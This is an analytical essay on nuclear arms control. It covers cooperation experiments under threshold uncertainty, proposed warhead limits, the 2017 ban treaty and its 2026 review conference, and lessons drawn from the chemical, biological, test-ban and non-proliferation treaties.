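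| 150 | €10 to €20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold reduced it sharply. Sixteen of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold contributed so little that they were certain to miss it. The other four still had at least an 80 percent chance of missing it, and all four did. The 20 groups pledged slightly more than the groups that knew the threshold, then gave about half of what they had pledged.

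The prices in the game explain why. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other players are doing their part, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point. The chip costs €1, but the player who buys it gains only €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the usual €0.05. The ten players together gain €2, so everyone would be better off if everyone bought chips, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

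When the threshold is unknown, partial effort by a government acting alone therefore has some chance of being enough. But in a group of governments, the same uncertainty removes each member's fear that one broken promise will cause the disaster.

Narrowing the range of possible thresholds helps only if the range becomes very narrow. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg repeated the game with smaller ranges. No group avoided the loss when the range was 135 to 165 or 140 to 160, but four in ten did when it was 145 to 155.

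Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, found that uncertainty about the threshold had a weaker effect in a game played by groups of six over ten rounds. The average chance of avoiding the catastrophe was 90 percent when the threshold was known to be $120. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the chance was 42 percent, compared with almost zero in the 2012 experiment. They suggest that uncertainty does less damage when people play repeatedly and can see what others give.

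The different ranges may explain much of this. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups contributed 77 of a possible 200 chips (39 percent), and Hurlstone's groups contributed a similar share, $101 of a possible $240 (42 percent). In Hurlstone's game every dollar improved the odds, so this gave them a 42 percent chance of safety. In the earlier game the first 100 chips did nothing to prevent the loss, so contributing 77 had no effect on the risk.

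Halfway through the game, Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. These groups' average chance of success was 61 percent, though with only ten groups in each version, the improvement could be due to luck. A total of $22 from each player would have guaranteed success. Most groups aimed for about $20 a player, enough to reach the middle of the range, and only two of the ten gave enough to guarantee success.

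Students with a few euros at stake may not behave like governments, and a player who contributes to the fund is not giving up something he thinks protects him. Still, the results suggest that fear of a catastrophe may not sustain an agreement if nobody knows how much effort would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that penalize countries for staying out. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did this by restricting trade with countries that had not joined.

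### How few warheads would be few enough

The worst outcome of a nuclear war might become possible only above a certain number of weapons. *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) proposes a limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for the whole world. Baum starts from studies of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 such weapons, which by one estimate would put at least 2 billion people at risk of starvation. The studies do not directly indicate a permanent collapse of civilization, but they leave out epidemics and further wars that a famine might cause. Because a collapse would affect all later generations, Baum chose a lower number as a precaution, and he would raise it if research showed that more weapons were safe. He admits that the limit does not strictly guarantee safety, since a war with 50 weapons could set off an arms race and then a larger war.

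Other researchers have proposed higher limits. Baum notes that Richard Turco and Carl Sagan suggested at most a few hundred survivable warheads on each side. Alan Robock and Owen Toon suggested about 200 each for the United States and Russia, with no change to other countries' arsenals.

States have eliminated about five-sixths of the warheads that existed in the 1980s. To reach 50, they would have to eliminate 99.6 percent of the rest, and North Korea alone now has more than 50. If Baum's number is right, the reductions so far have not removed the worst case, and halving today's arsenals would not remove it either.

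But such cuts could still save many lives. In the studies Baum cites, a war with 4,000 weapons would cool the planet by about 8°C and one with 1,200 by about 4°C, so cutting the number by 70 percent would halve the cooling. If the higher famine estimates are right, cuts that made a war between Russia and the United States no deadlier than one between India and Pakistan would prevent about 3 billion deaths without coming near Baum's limit. Those cuts could be an enormous success at reducing expected deaths even if they failed to rule out the collapse of civilization.

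Nobody knows where the threshold is, because scientists disagree widely about how much soot nuclear weapons would put in the stratosphere. On the lowest estimate, it would take about 3,400 Hiroshima-sized weapons to put as much there as 50 would on the highest. Students stopped cooperating when the top of the range was only twice the bottom, so fear of nuclear winter alone is unlikely to bring nine governments to agree on a number of weapons.

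The danger depends on the power of the warheads and whether they hit cities, as well as on how many there are. The Strategist's *On the eve of destruction? (Part 2)* (2018) suggests a treaty that would ban fusion weapons and limit explosive yields to kilotons rather than megatons. It argues that modern missiles are accurate enough that deterrence should not need larger warheads. Such a treaty might reduce the fires from a war even if the number of weapons stayed the same.

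Baum looks for weapons that would let states keep deterring enemies without risking nuclear winter. The three kinds he finds most promising are biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, neutron bombs exploded at altitude, and nuclear weapons exploded high enough to disable electrical systems. He calls these findings tentative and gives little attention to whether the weapons would be politically acceptable. States that built anthrax weapons would violate the Biological Weapons Convention, so his proposal could weaken an existing ban to make nuclear cuts easier.

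### Low numbers and zero

Smaller arsenals could also make war more likely. *Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament* (Miles, 2018) argues that when each side has few weapons, it is more tempting to find and destroy the other side's before they can be launched, and missile defenses have a better chance of stopping those that survive. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of an enemy's warheads and defenses could stop ten of the survivors, an enemy that started with 1,000 warheads would have 100 left and could still hit back with 90, while one that started with 100 would have only ten left, and the defenses could stop them all.

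This danger has to be weighed against the reduced damage. If cuts lowered the death toll of a war from 5 billion to 2 billion, expected deaths would fall unless war became at least two and a half times as likely. Miles doesn't estimate how much the probability would rise. He reports that the Obama administration thought the United States and Russia could each safely cut their deployed strategic warheads to a third below the New START limit. That would leave about 2,070 between them, roughly 40 times Baum's limit for the entire world.

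Even after eliminating their last weapons, states could rearm. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling warned that former nuclear powers would keep plans to rebuild quickly. Any serious crisis could then start a race to rearm, and the winner could attack or coerce the others. Miles makes a similar argument from the Second World War, when few people knew how to build a bomb, but Germany tried to get one and the United States built and used it. He thinks disarmament might increase the risk of nuclear war more than any other single act, unless states could rule out rearmament during a war. If they couldn't, they would have to eliminate war first, beginning with disputes such as those over Ukraine, Korea and the South China Sea.

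A commenter on Miles's article pointed out that a war fought with a few newly built bombs would be terrible, but much less destructive than one fought with today's arsenals. So even if Miles is right about the probability, abolition could lower the expected loss.

Schell had already answered the main objection in *The Abolition* by arguing that the ability to rebuild would deter cheating. A country would have little to gain from secretly building a few bombs, because its rivals could soon build their own. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), Perkovich and Acton reply to the common remark that nuclear weapons "cannot be disinvented". They say this is true of every human creation, yet the world no longer tolerates gas chambers like those of Nazi Germany and has prohibited the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The comparison with the chemicals is limited, because a country that makes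 them secretly gains some money, whereas a country with the only nuclear weapons could dominate its neighbors.

The disagreement between Schelling and Schell depends on how long a cheater would be the only state with nuclear weapons. This can be written as

lead = time to detect the cheating + time rivals need to rebuild − time the cheater needs.

If every country needs six months to rebuild its weapons and inspectors discover the cheating after one month, the cheater's lead is only one month. If the cheater still needs six months but inspectors take five months and the rivals need a year to rebuild, the lead is 11 months. When all countries can rebuild equally fast, the lead equals the time it takes to detect the cheating, so faster detection does more for stability than faster production.

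Even a short lead could be dangerous, because a cheater might use its first few bombs to destroy the factories its rivals would need to rebuild their arsenals. Unlike submarines, these factories can't hide at sea. Governments could protect them and keep materials ready inside, but the disarmed world would then look more like one with small arsenals. Inspection would also have to cover much more than the former nuclear powers. Perkovich and Acton say that every state with reactors, enrichment plants, uranium reserves or even ports through which nuclear materials pass would have to accept stricter controls. Weak inspection in any one of these states could endanger the others.

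If Schell is right, states could go to zero once they could detect cheating quickly and protect their means of rebuilding. If Miles is right, they should stop reducing their arsenals while each can still retaliate after a first strike. Baum would have them stop at about 50 warheads in total until research showed that a higher number was safe, but this would be hard to combine with Miles's condition. Shared equally among nine states, 50 warheads would be five or six each, and a state that kept all its warheads on one submarine would lose its entire deterrent if an enemy found the submarine. Pausing at a few hundred warheads would make retaliation easier to preserve but leave Baum's worst case possible.

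## Judging a prohibition

A prohibition avoids the problem of choosing a safe number of warheads by setting the number at zero for everyone. Its value depends on the answers to five questions that also apply to any other measure.

1. How much risk would it remove if everyone obeyed it?
2. Do the states that have the dangerous weapons join?
3. Would other states discover a breach in time to respond?
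4. What does it cost, and what new risks does it bring?
5. What remains if a party leaves?

A prohibition that does badly on one question can have no direct effect, even if it does well on the others. Suppose a ban would end a danger if everyone obeyed it, but none of the states that join have the weapons. The ban can then lower the risk only indirectly, by changing what other states do. A modest limit might remove only a tenth of the risk from the states that accept it. If those states account for 80 percent of the danger and comply nine times in ten, the limit lowers the total risk by about 7 percent (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9).

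### The ban treaty of 2017

On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018, *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). The treaty bars its members from developing, testing, making, possessing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons (United Nations, 2017). Members also may not let another state station the weapons on their territory, or help or encourage anyone to break these rules.

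A nuclear-armed state can disarm first and then join the treaty, or join with its weapons and then destroy them. If it joins first, it must take the weapons off operational status at once and follow a binding plan to eliminate them and the factories that make them. In 2022 the members gave such a state ten years to finish, according to Reaching Critical Will's *States parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons adopt strong declaration and action plan*. Russia would have to dismantle about 540 warheads a year to meet that deadline. A state that hosts another country's weapons would have 90 days to have them removed, SIPRI reports.

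If every state obeyed these rules, almost all of the nuclear danger would disappear, leaving only the risk that someone might rearm. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any of the 33 "umbrella" states, which have no nuclear weapons of their own but rely on an ally's. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* counted 74 members at the end of 2025, and 60 of those already belonged to regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. For most members, then, joining barely changed which weapons they could have.

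The treaty's rules on inspection are uneven. A member that has never had nuclear weapons must accept the standard safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which mainly cover the nuclear material it declares. It need not accept the agency's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to look for secret work, but it must keep the protocol if it has already accepted it. A state that gives up its weapons must accept safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material. The members are to designate an international authority to check the dismantlement.

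Any member can leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. A government that feared defeat might ignore that rule, but it would still have to rebuild its weapons factories before it could replace its old arsenal, and its rivals might notice in time to respond.

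Current members give up very little under the treaty, so even a tiny reduction in risk would justify it. Its value therefore depends on whether it affects the armed states, and whether that effect is good.

### What the first Review Conference did

The members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 for their first conference to review the treaty. The treaty had 75 members by then, and 26 signatories and 46 observer states also attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The final declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, and called on all other states to join. The members also asked the armed states to keep their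 weapons under human control, because they feared the use of AI in command and early warning systems.

The members' main practical decision was a program, to be managed by the United Nations, that will match communities affected by nuclear explosions with governments and organizations that offer help. States have set off more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945. The members put off creating an international trust fund to pay for medical care and clean-up, and set up a committee to work on it instead, according to Jiji Press' Japanese report *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. In 2022 they had agreed to start work on the fund. Their next meeting is in November 2028.

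Before the conference, Laura Rose Brown argued that help for victims would be a key test of the treaty's credibility. In *Preparing for the First Review Conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, she warned members against putting procedure ahead of results. The conference did only moderately well by that standard, since the new program depends on voluntary offers. Members can help victims without the nuclear-armed states, so delays in doing so are harder to excuse than the lack of disarmament.

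The mechanism for verifying disarmament is also unfinished. Members at the conference stressed the need to advance it, the Vietnam News Agency reported. They have some time because no nuclear-armed state is about to join. But a government considering joining would want to know who would inspect it and its rivals, and it might drop the idea if members hadn't settled that yet.

### Whether stigma can work without the armed states

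Supporters expect the treaty to make nuclear weapons shameful to own, much as earlier treaties did with poison gas, though they do not expect the nuclear-armed states to join soon. In *One Year In* (2026), Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, who work for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argue that the treaty is strengthening norms against the weapons and building a framework for eliminating them. Norwegian People's Aid holds that each new member adds to the political pressure for disarmament.

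Allies of the armed states are probably the most direct route for that pressure. According to the group, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and Belarus all host foreign nuclear weapons. If voters in one of these countries persuaded their government to join the ban, the weapons would have to be removed within 90 days, even if the state that owns them had not accepted it. Other allies could stop taking part in nuclear exercises. These steps would make the armed states' arsenals more awkward to operate and to justify in public.

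So far the allies have mostly moved the other way. Some umbrella states that oppose the treaty sent observers to the members' first two meetings, but none attended the third, in March 2025. Norwegian People's Aid links this to the tense security situation in Europe. NATO members and Japan stayed away again in 2026. Politicians in several countries have also discussed hosting nuclear weapons for the first time, and debate about acquiring them has grown in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea.

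The arsenals show no sign of an effect either. The number of usable warheads reached its lowest point, 9,272, in 2017, the year states adopted the treaty, and has risen every year since, by 473 in all. The treaty's defenders can reply that the rise might have been larger without it, and that stigma takes decades to build. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test, since its supporters could say the same however many warheads the armed states built.

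Melissa Parke, who leads the abolition campaign, said the 2026 conference did influence the nuclear powers. She pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had expanded its law on compensating victims. The conference may have contributed to these steps, but a government can compensate the victims of old tests without giving up any warheads.

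An experiment on American opinion gives some evidence of how firm the stigma is. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 people. Some saw arguments the US government had used against the treaty, others saw a negative cue from a social group, and a control group saw no criticism. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, found no serious errors and added separate results for men and women.

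| Message | Change in support for joining, in points | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty has weak verification and enforcement | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| The US needs the weapons for protection | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| The treaty undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |
| Negative cue from a social group | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |

Among respondents who saw no criticism of the treaty, 58 percent of men and 72 percent of women supported joining. If the sample was evenly split between men and women, that is about 65 percent overall, and the most effective message would have lowered support to about 46 percent. One short message was apparently enough to end majority support. The estimates are rough, however, and the effect of the argument about the Non-Proliferation Treaty could be close to zero.

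This weakens the hope that American voters will force their government to join, because officials can repeat such messages as often as they like. It does less damage to the broader idea of stigma, since Herzog and colleagues found that the messages did little to change people's existing opposition to nuclear arms. Respondents also heard only one side, and in a real campaign supporters would answer back. The experiment did not measure how long the effects lasted or whether a change in opinion would have changed policy.

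The three official arguments are also the main objections to the treaty. The claim that the country needs nuclear weapons for protection belongs to the old dispute about deterrence. The complaint about verification is partly right, because the treaty leaves so much to be settled later.

The complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks weaker. Norwegian People's Aid reports that 73 states belong to all five of the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The ban treaty is one of the five and had 74 members, so all but one of its members also belong to the other four. They have evidently not used the ban to escape their older commitments. Quarrels between the ban's supporters and opponents could still do damage. *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* argues that whether the treaties are compatible depends on how the two sides handle the dispute, and that both need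 to get past an emotional polarization.

Critics can also object that stigma works best where people are free to protest. A campaign might persuade Britain and France to disarm but have no effect on Russia, China or North Korea. That would cut the world's warheads by 595, or about 5 percent, and leave Europe with no nuclear weapons except Russia's and any that the United States kept there. It is unclear whether this would make war less likely. Supporters of the treaty need a better answer than the hope that stigma will eventually influence every nuclear-armed state.

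The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a useful precedent for a nuclear ban because Russia, China and the United States never joined it. Its members destroyed more than 50 million mines, and the stigma influenced even the United States, which used almost none for years. But the stigma weakened when members felt threatened by a neighbor that had never accepted the ban. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided that they might need mines and left the treaty. Governments think nuclear weapons matter far more to their survival than landmines do, so a stigma against nuclear weapons would have to withstand much stronger pressure.

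World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* is hopeful, but notes that Nina Tannenwald, a leading scholar of the taboo on using nuclear weapons, has asked whether that taboo is vanishing. The taboo is older than the treaty, and its survival may matter more than which states join the treaty, because a government that keeps nuclear weapons but regards their use as unthinkable is much less dangerous than one that would consider using them.

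### Two bans that the holders joined

Almost every state has joined the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, including the states with the largest programs. At the end of 2025, the biological convention had 189 members and the chemical convention had 193. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of membership from the effect of inspection.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. It then built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of workers, many of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat.

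Outsiders had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, when the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had breached the convention.

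Inspectors might have helped. American and British experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991 left convinced that the program was for making weapons, although their hosts denied it. But inspectors could also have missed a lot, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a laboratory can grow a new stock from a small sample. In Iraq after the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors with unusually wide powers needed about four years to get the government to admit that it had produced biological weapons.

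The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them under inspection. The convention set a deadline of 2007, which members could extend to 2012. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stock in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline, even though it was rich and wanted to finish. That record makes the ten-year deadline in the nuclear ban treaty look optimistic.

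Some members kept or rebuilt hidden stocks. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 its forces used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW identified the Syrian government as responsible, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The convention's members voted in 2018 to let the OPCW name attackers itself, and in 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. These measures have not brought the people who ordered the 2017 attacks to trial.

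Inspection explains part of the difference between the two conventions. A chemical arsenal is large and hard to replace quickly, and inspectors can count the shells as workers destroy them. Whether governments thought they needed the weapons also mattered. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed and without inspection, because Richard Nixon's advisers thought the country did not need them. The Soviet Union later joined the convention and violated it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors might have corrected that belief, which is a reason to have inspections even where they cannot find every violation.

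By the 1990s many generals also considered chemical weapons a burden. Gas is unreliable on the battlefield, and the old shells were leaking. The United States and other countries helped Russia pay to destroy its stock. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, which gave states with a chemical industry a reason to join. The nuclear ban treaty has no similar penalty for staying out, and its members would find it hard to impose one on the nine nuclear-armed states.

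A nuclear ban would also have to catch smaller amounts of cheating than the chemical weapons ban does. Hiding 1 percent of the declared chemical stockpile would have left members with about 720 tonnes, enough to kill many people but not to threaten civilization. One percent of today's nuclear warheads is about 122, more than twice Baum's proposed limit for the whole world. Inspections good enough for chemical weapons might therefore be too weak for a nuclear ban.

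### Bans on what nobody yet had

States find it easier to give up a weapon before they have built it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union joined treaties that banned certain weapons from whole regions.

| Treaty | What members give up | What they may still do | How they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Use soldiers and military equipment for research | Observers may visit any station at any time |
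| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon | Send missiles through space | No inspection of satellites in orbit |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | The same weapons on the ocean floor, beyond 12 nautical miles from the coast | Operate submarines with nuclear missiles | Observation, with inspection by agreement |

These bans have held fairly well. Their members gave up little, since missiles and submarines already did what a bomb in orbit or on the seabed would have done, usually better. It is therefore hard to know how much danger the bans removed, because neither country may have been going to build such weapons anyway. But each might have built them out of fear that the other would, and the treaties gave both a reason to hold back while costing almost no money.

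The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has faced the most strain. In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile that could put a warhead into orbit. The US government decided that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Nobody inspects satellites in orbit, so other countries would have to rely on their own intelligence to check Russia's denial.

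Nuclear-weapon-free zones apply the same idea to inhabited regions. Latin America and the Caribbean created the first with the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, as a regional official noted in the United Nations' *Entrenched Belief in Nuclear Deterrence as Defence Keeps Fear of Annihilation Alive*. Others followed in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Norwegian People's Aid counts 105 of the 115 states covered by the five treaties as members.

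Most of these states had no plans to build a bomb, but a few could have done so. Argentina and Brazil worked on technology that might have given them one. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers, the two countries created a joint inspection agency in 1991 and brought the Tlatelolco treaty fully into force in 1994. South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them before African states opened their own treaty for signature in 1996. In all three countries a political change came first, and the treaties then made that change harder to reverse and gave neighbors a way to check compliance.

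A zone also reduces its members' reasons for wanting the weapon. Argentina has less need of a bomb if Brazil has none, and vice versa, even if no nuclear-armed state cooperates. The armed states can reduce those reasons further by promising not to attack a zone's members with nuclear weapons, although they have been slower to do so in some regions than in others.

Zones are also less demanding than the 2017 ban treaty, so a US ally can join one while still depending on nuclear deterrence. Australia belongs to the South Pacific zone and relies on American nuclear weapons for its defense, which the treaty's clause on encouragement would not allow.

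### When to choose a prohibition

A prohibition is most clearly proportionate when nobody yet has the weapon, or when those who have it no longer value it much. Members then give up so little that even a small, uncertain reduction in risk justifies the effort. Waiting makes such a ban harder, because once a state has built the weapon, trained people to use it and made plans that depend on it, the ban requires a sacrifice and much stricter inspection.

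For weapons that states consider vital, a ban makes sense as the main response only if the states that hold them join it together and can detect cheating before it gives anyone a decisive advantage. The nuclear ban treaty does not yet meet either condition. Joining can still be sensible for countries without nuclear weapons, since it requires little of them and might make the weapons harder to defend politically. But they would be making a mistake if they relied on the ban and neglected measures that the nuclear-armed states might accept.

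A single violation is weak evidence that a ban is failing. Syria's attacks were a serious breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but other members went on destroying their stocks. It is more worrying when members know of a breach and avoid using the tools they have, because each refusal to act makes violating the ban look less risky. Any member of the convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

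Departures under pressure are another warning, particularly if the states most likely to need the weapon are the ones leaving. So is a growing gap between membership and behavior. The nuclear ban treaty gained members while the number of usable warheads rose for nine years in a row, and the allies that most need persuading stopped sending observers. If a country that hosts American weapons sent an observer to the 2028 meeting or asked for the weapons' removal, that would be better evidence for the stigma theory than ten more members from regions already free of nuclear weapons.

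## Judging limits and inspection

States that would never give up their nuclear weapons may still agree to keep fewer of them, or to stop testing them in certain places. The states that matter most are therefore more likely to join a limit than a ban. But the amount of risk a limit removes is harder to judge than with a ban, because its members can put their effort into whatever the limit doesn't cover.

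### The 1963 test ban

By the early 1960s, fallout from nuclear tests had become a public health concern. A study of baby teeth in St. Louis found more strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in the 1960s than in the 1950s, according to Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?* The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban on all tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed.

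The main obstacle to a full test ban was inspection. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads debris that other countries can detect from far away, but on a seismograph a small underground test can look like an earthquake. Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomacy, they thought a ban without strict controls would set a bad precedent for later agreements. Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

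In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections a year. Arthur Dean, the US negotiator, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter. One participant, in a recollection published by the National Academies, thought the two sides might have settled on four or five. But when the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused any inspections.

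An example shows how much the number mattered. Suppose seismographs recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and inspectors chose at random which ones to visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 42% |
| 8 | 8% | 58% |

None of these numbers gives much protection against a single test, but all of them would make a long secret program risky. A single test would also have added little to what either country had learned from its many earlier tests. On these assumptions, the difference between three inspections and eight was a poor reason to lose a complete ban. But Kennedy asked for more partly because he doubted that he could overcome the opposition of Senator Richard Russell and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who distrusted any test ban.

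The three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The negotiators initialed the text ten days after the talks began, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

None of the three tested in the atmosphere again. France and China did not sign, and continued until 1974 and 1980. The signatories moved their testing underground, and the US Defense Department began preparing for larger underground explosions the same month the treaty was ready for signature. By 1996 the United States had carried out 815 tests underground and 217 elsewhere, and the Soviet Union 496 underground and 219 elsewhere, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The Arms Control Association's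 *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that some underground explosions still leaked radioactive material into the air.

The treaty worked well as a measure against fallout. The countries responsible for most of the testing joined, they gave up little by complying, and other countries could detect a breach within days. But the treaty did little to reduce the danger of nuclear war, since designers kept developing new warheads and the world's stockpile grew for another two decades. States did not agree on a ban that included underground tests until 1996, and that treaty has never come into force.

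### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the number of countries with nuclear weapons. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members agree to forgo the weapons and accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Of the nine states that now have nuclear weapons, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

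Members declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts, take measurements, seal containers and install cameras. These safeguards are meant to detect diversion early enough for other countries to respond. The agency looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect such a loss within a month for material nearly ready for use in a weapon, three months for material in spent reactor fuel, and a year for uranium that still needs enriching.

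These deadlines do not guarantee a warning in time. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts takes only 7 to 10 days, so a state that already had the metal might finish before inspectors noticed it was missing. Inspectors who check mainly declared material can also miss a secret program. Iraq was a member of the treaty when it came close to building a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, and it had hidden much of the work.

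Even so, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The treaty may have restrained its members, or countries with no interest in the bomb may simply have been happy to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why it is hard to tell. Some governments never wanted nuclear weapons, while others wanted them but joined under pressure and then found inspections and the threat of sanctions in their way. Researchers cannot easily separate the two groups, because a government that wants the bomb has every reason to hide it. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

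Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used information about each country to estimate how likely it was to join the treaty in a given year. They then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join and were similar in other ways. The annual chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. If those rates stayed constant, about half of the non-members would pursue the weapons within ten years, compared with 11 percent of members.

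The matching cannot account for ambitions that governments kept secret, but we can work out how common those ambitions would have to be in each group to explain the whole result. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that each year states wanting the bomb have a 10 percent chance of pursuing it while all others have a 0.5 percent chance. To produce Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures, about 65 percent of non-members and only 7 percent of members would have to want the bomb, even though the two groups looked alike on everything the researchers measured. A gap that large seems unlikely, so the treaty probably caused some restraint, though perhaps less than the raw figures suggest.

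The treaty has been less successful at keeping its members united. Their review conference in May 2026 broke down largely over paragraph 15 of the draft, which stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues,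 even if they cannot ignore them.

Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, called the third failure "disastrous". But members' duty to accept inspections does not depend on a final document. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting harm if other governments conclude that opening their facilities to inspectors will not protect them from bombing, or might help an enemy choose targets.

### From SALT to New START

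The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their largest weapons in a series of increasingly detailed agreements.

| Agreement | Limit on each side | How they checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers, at about the number already built or under construction | Satellites and other national intelligence |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, including at one missile factory in each country |
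| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspections, data exchanges and information from missile tests |
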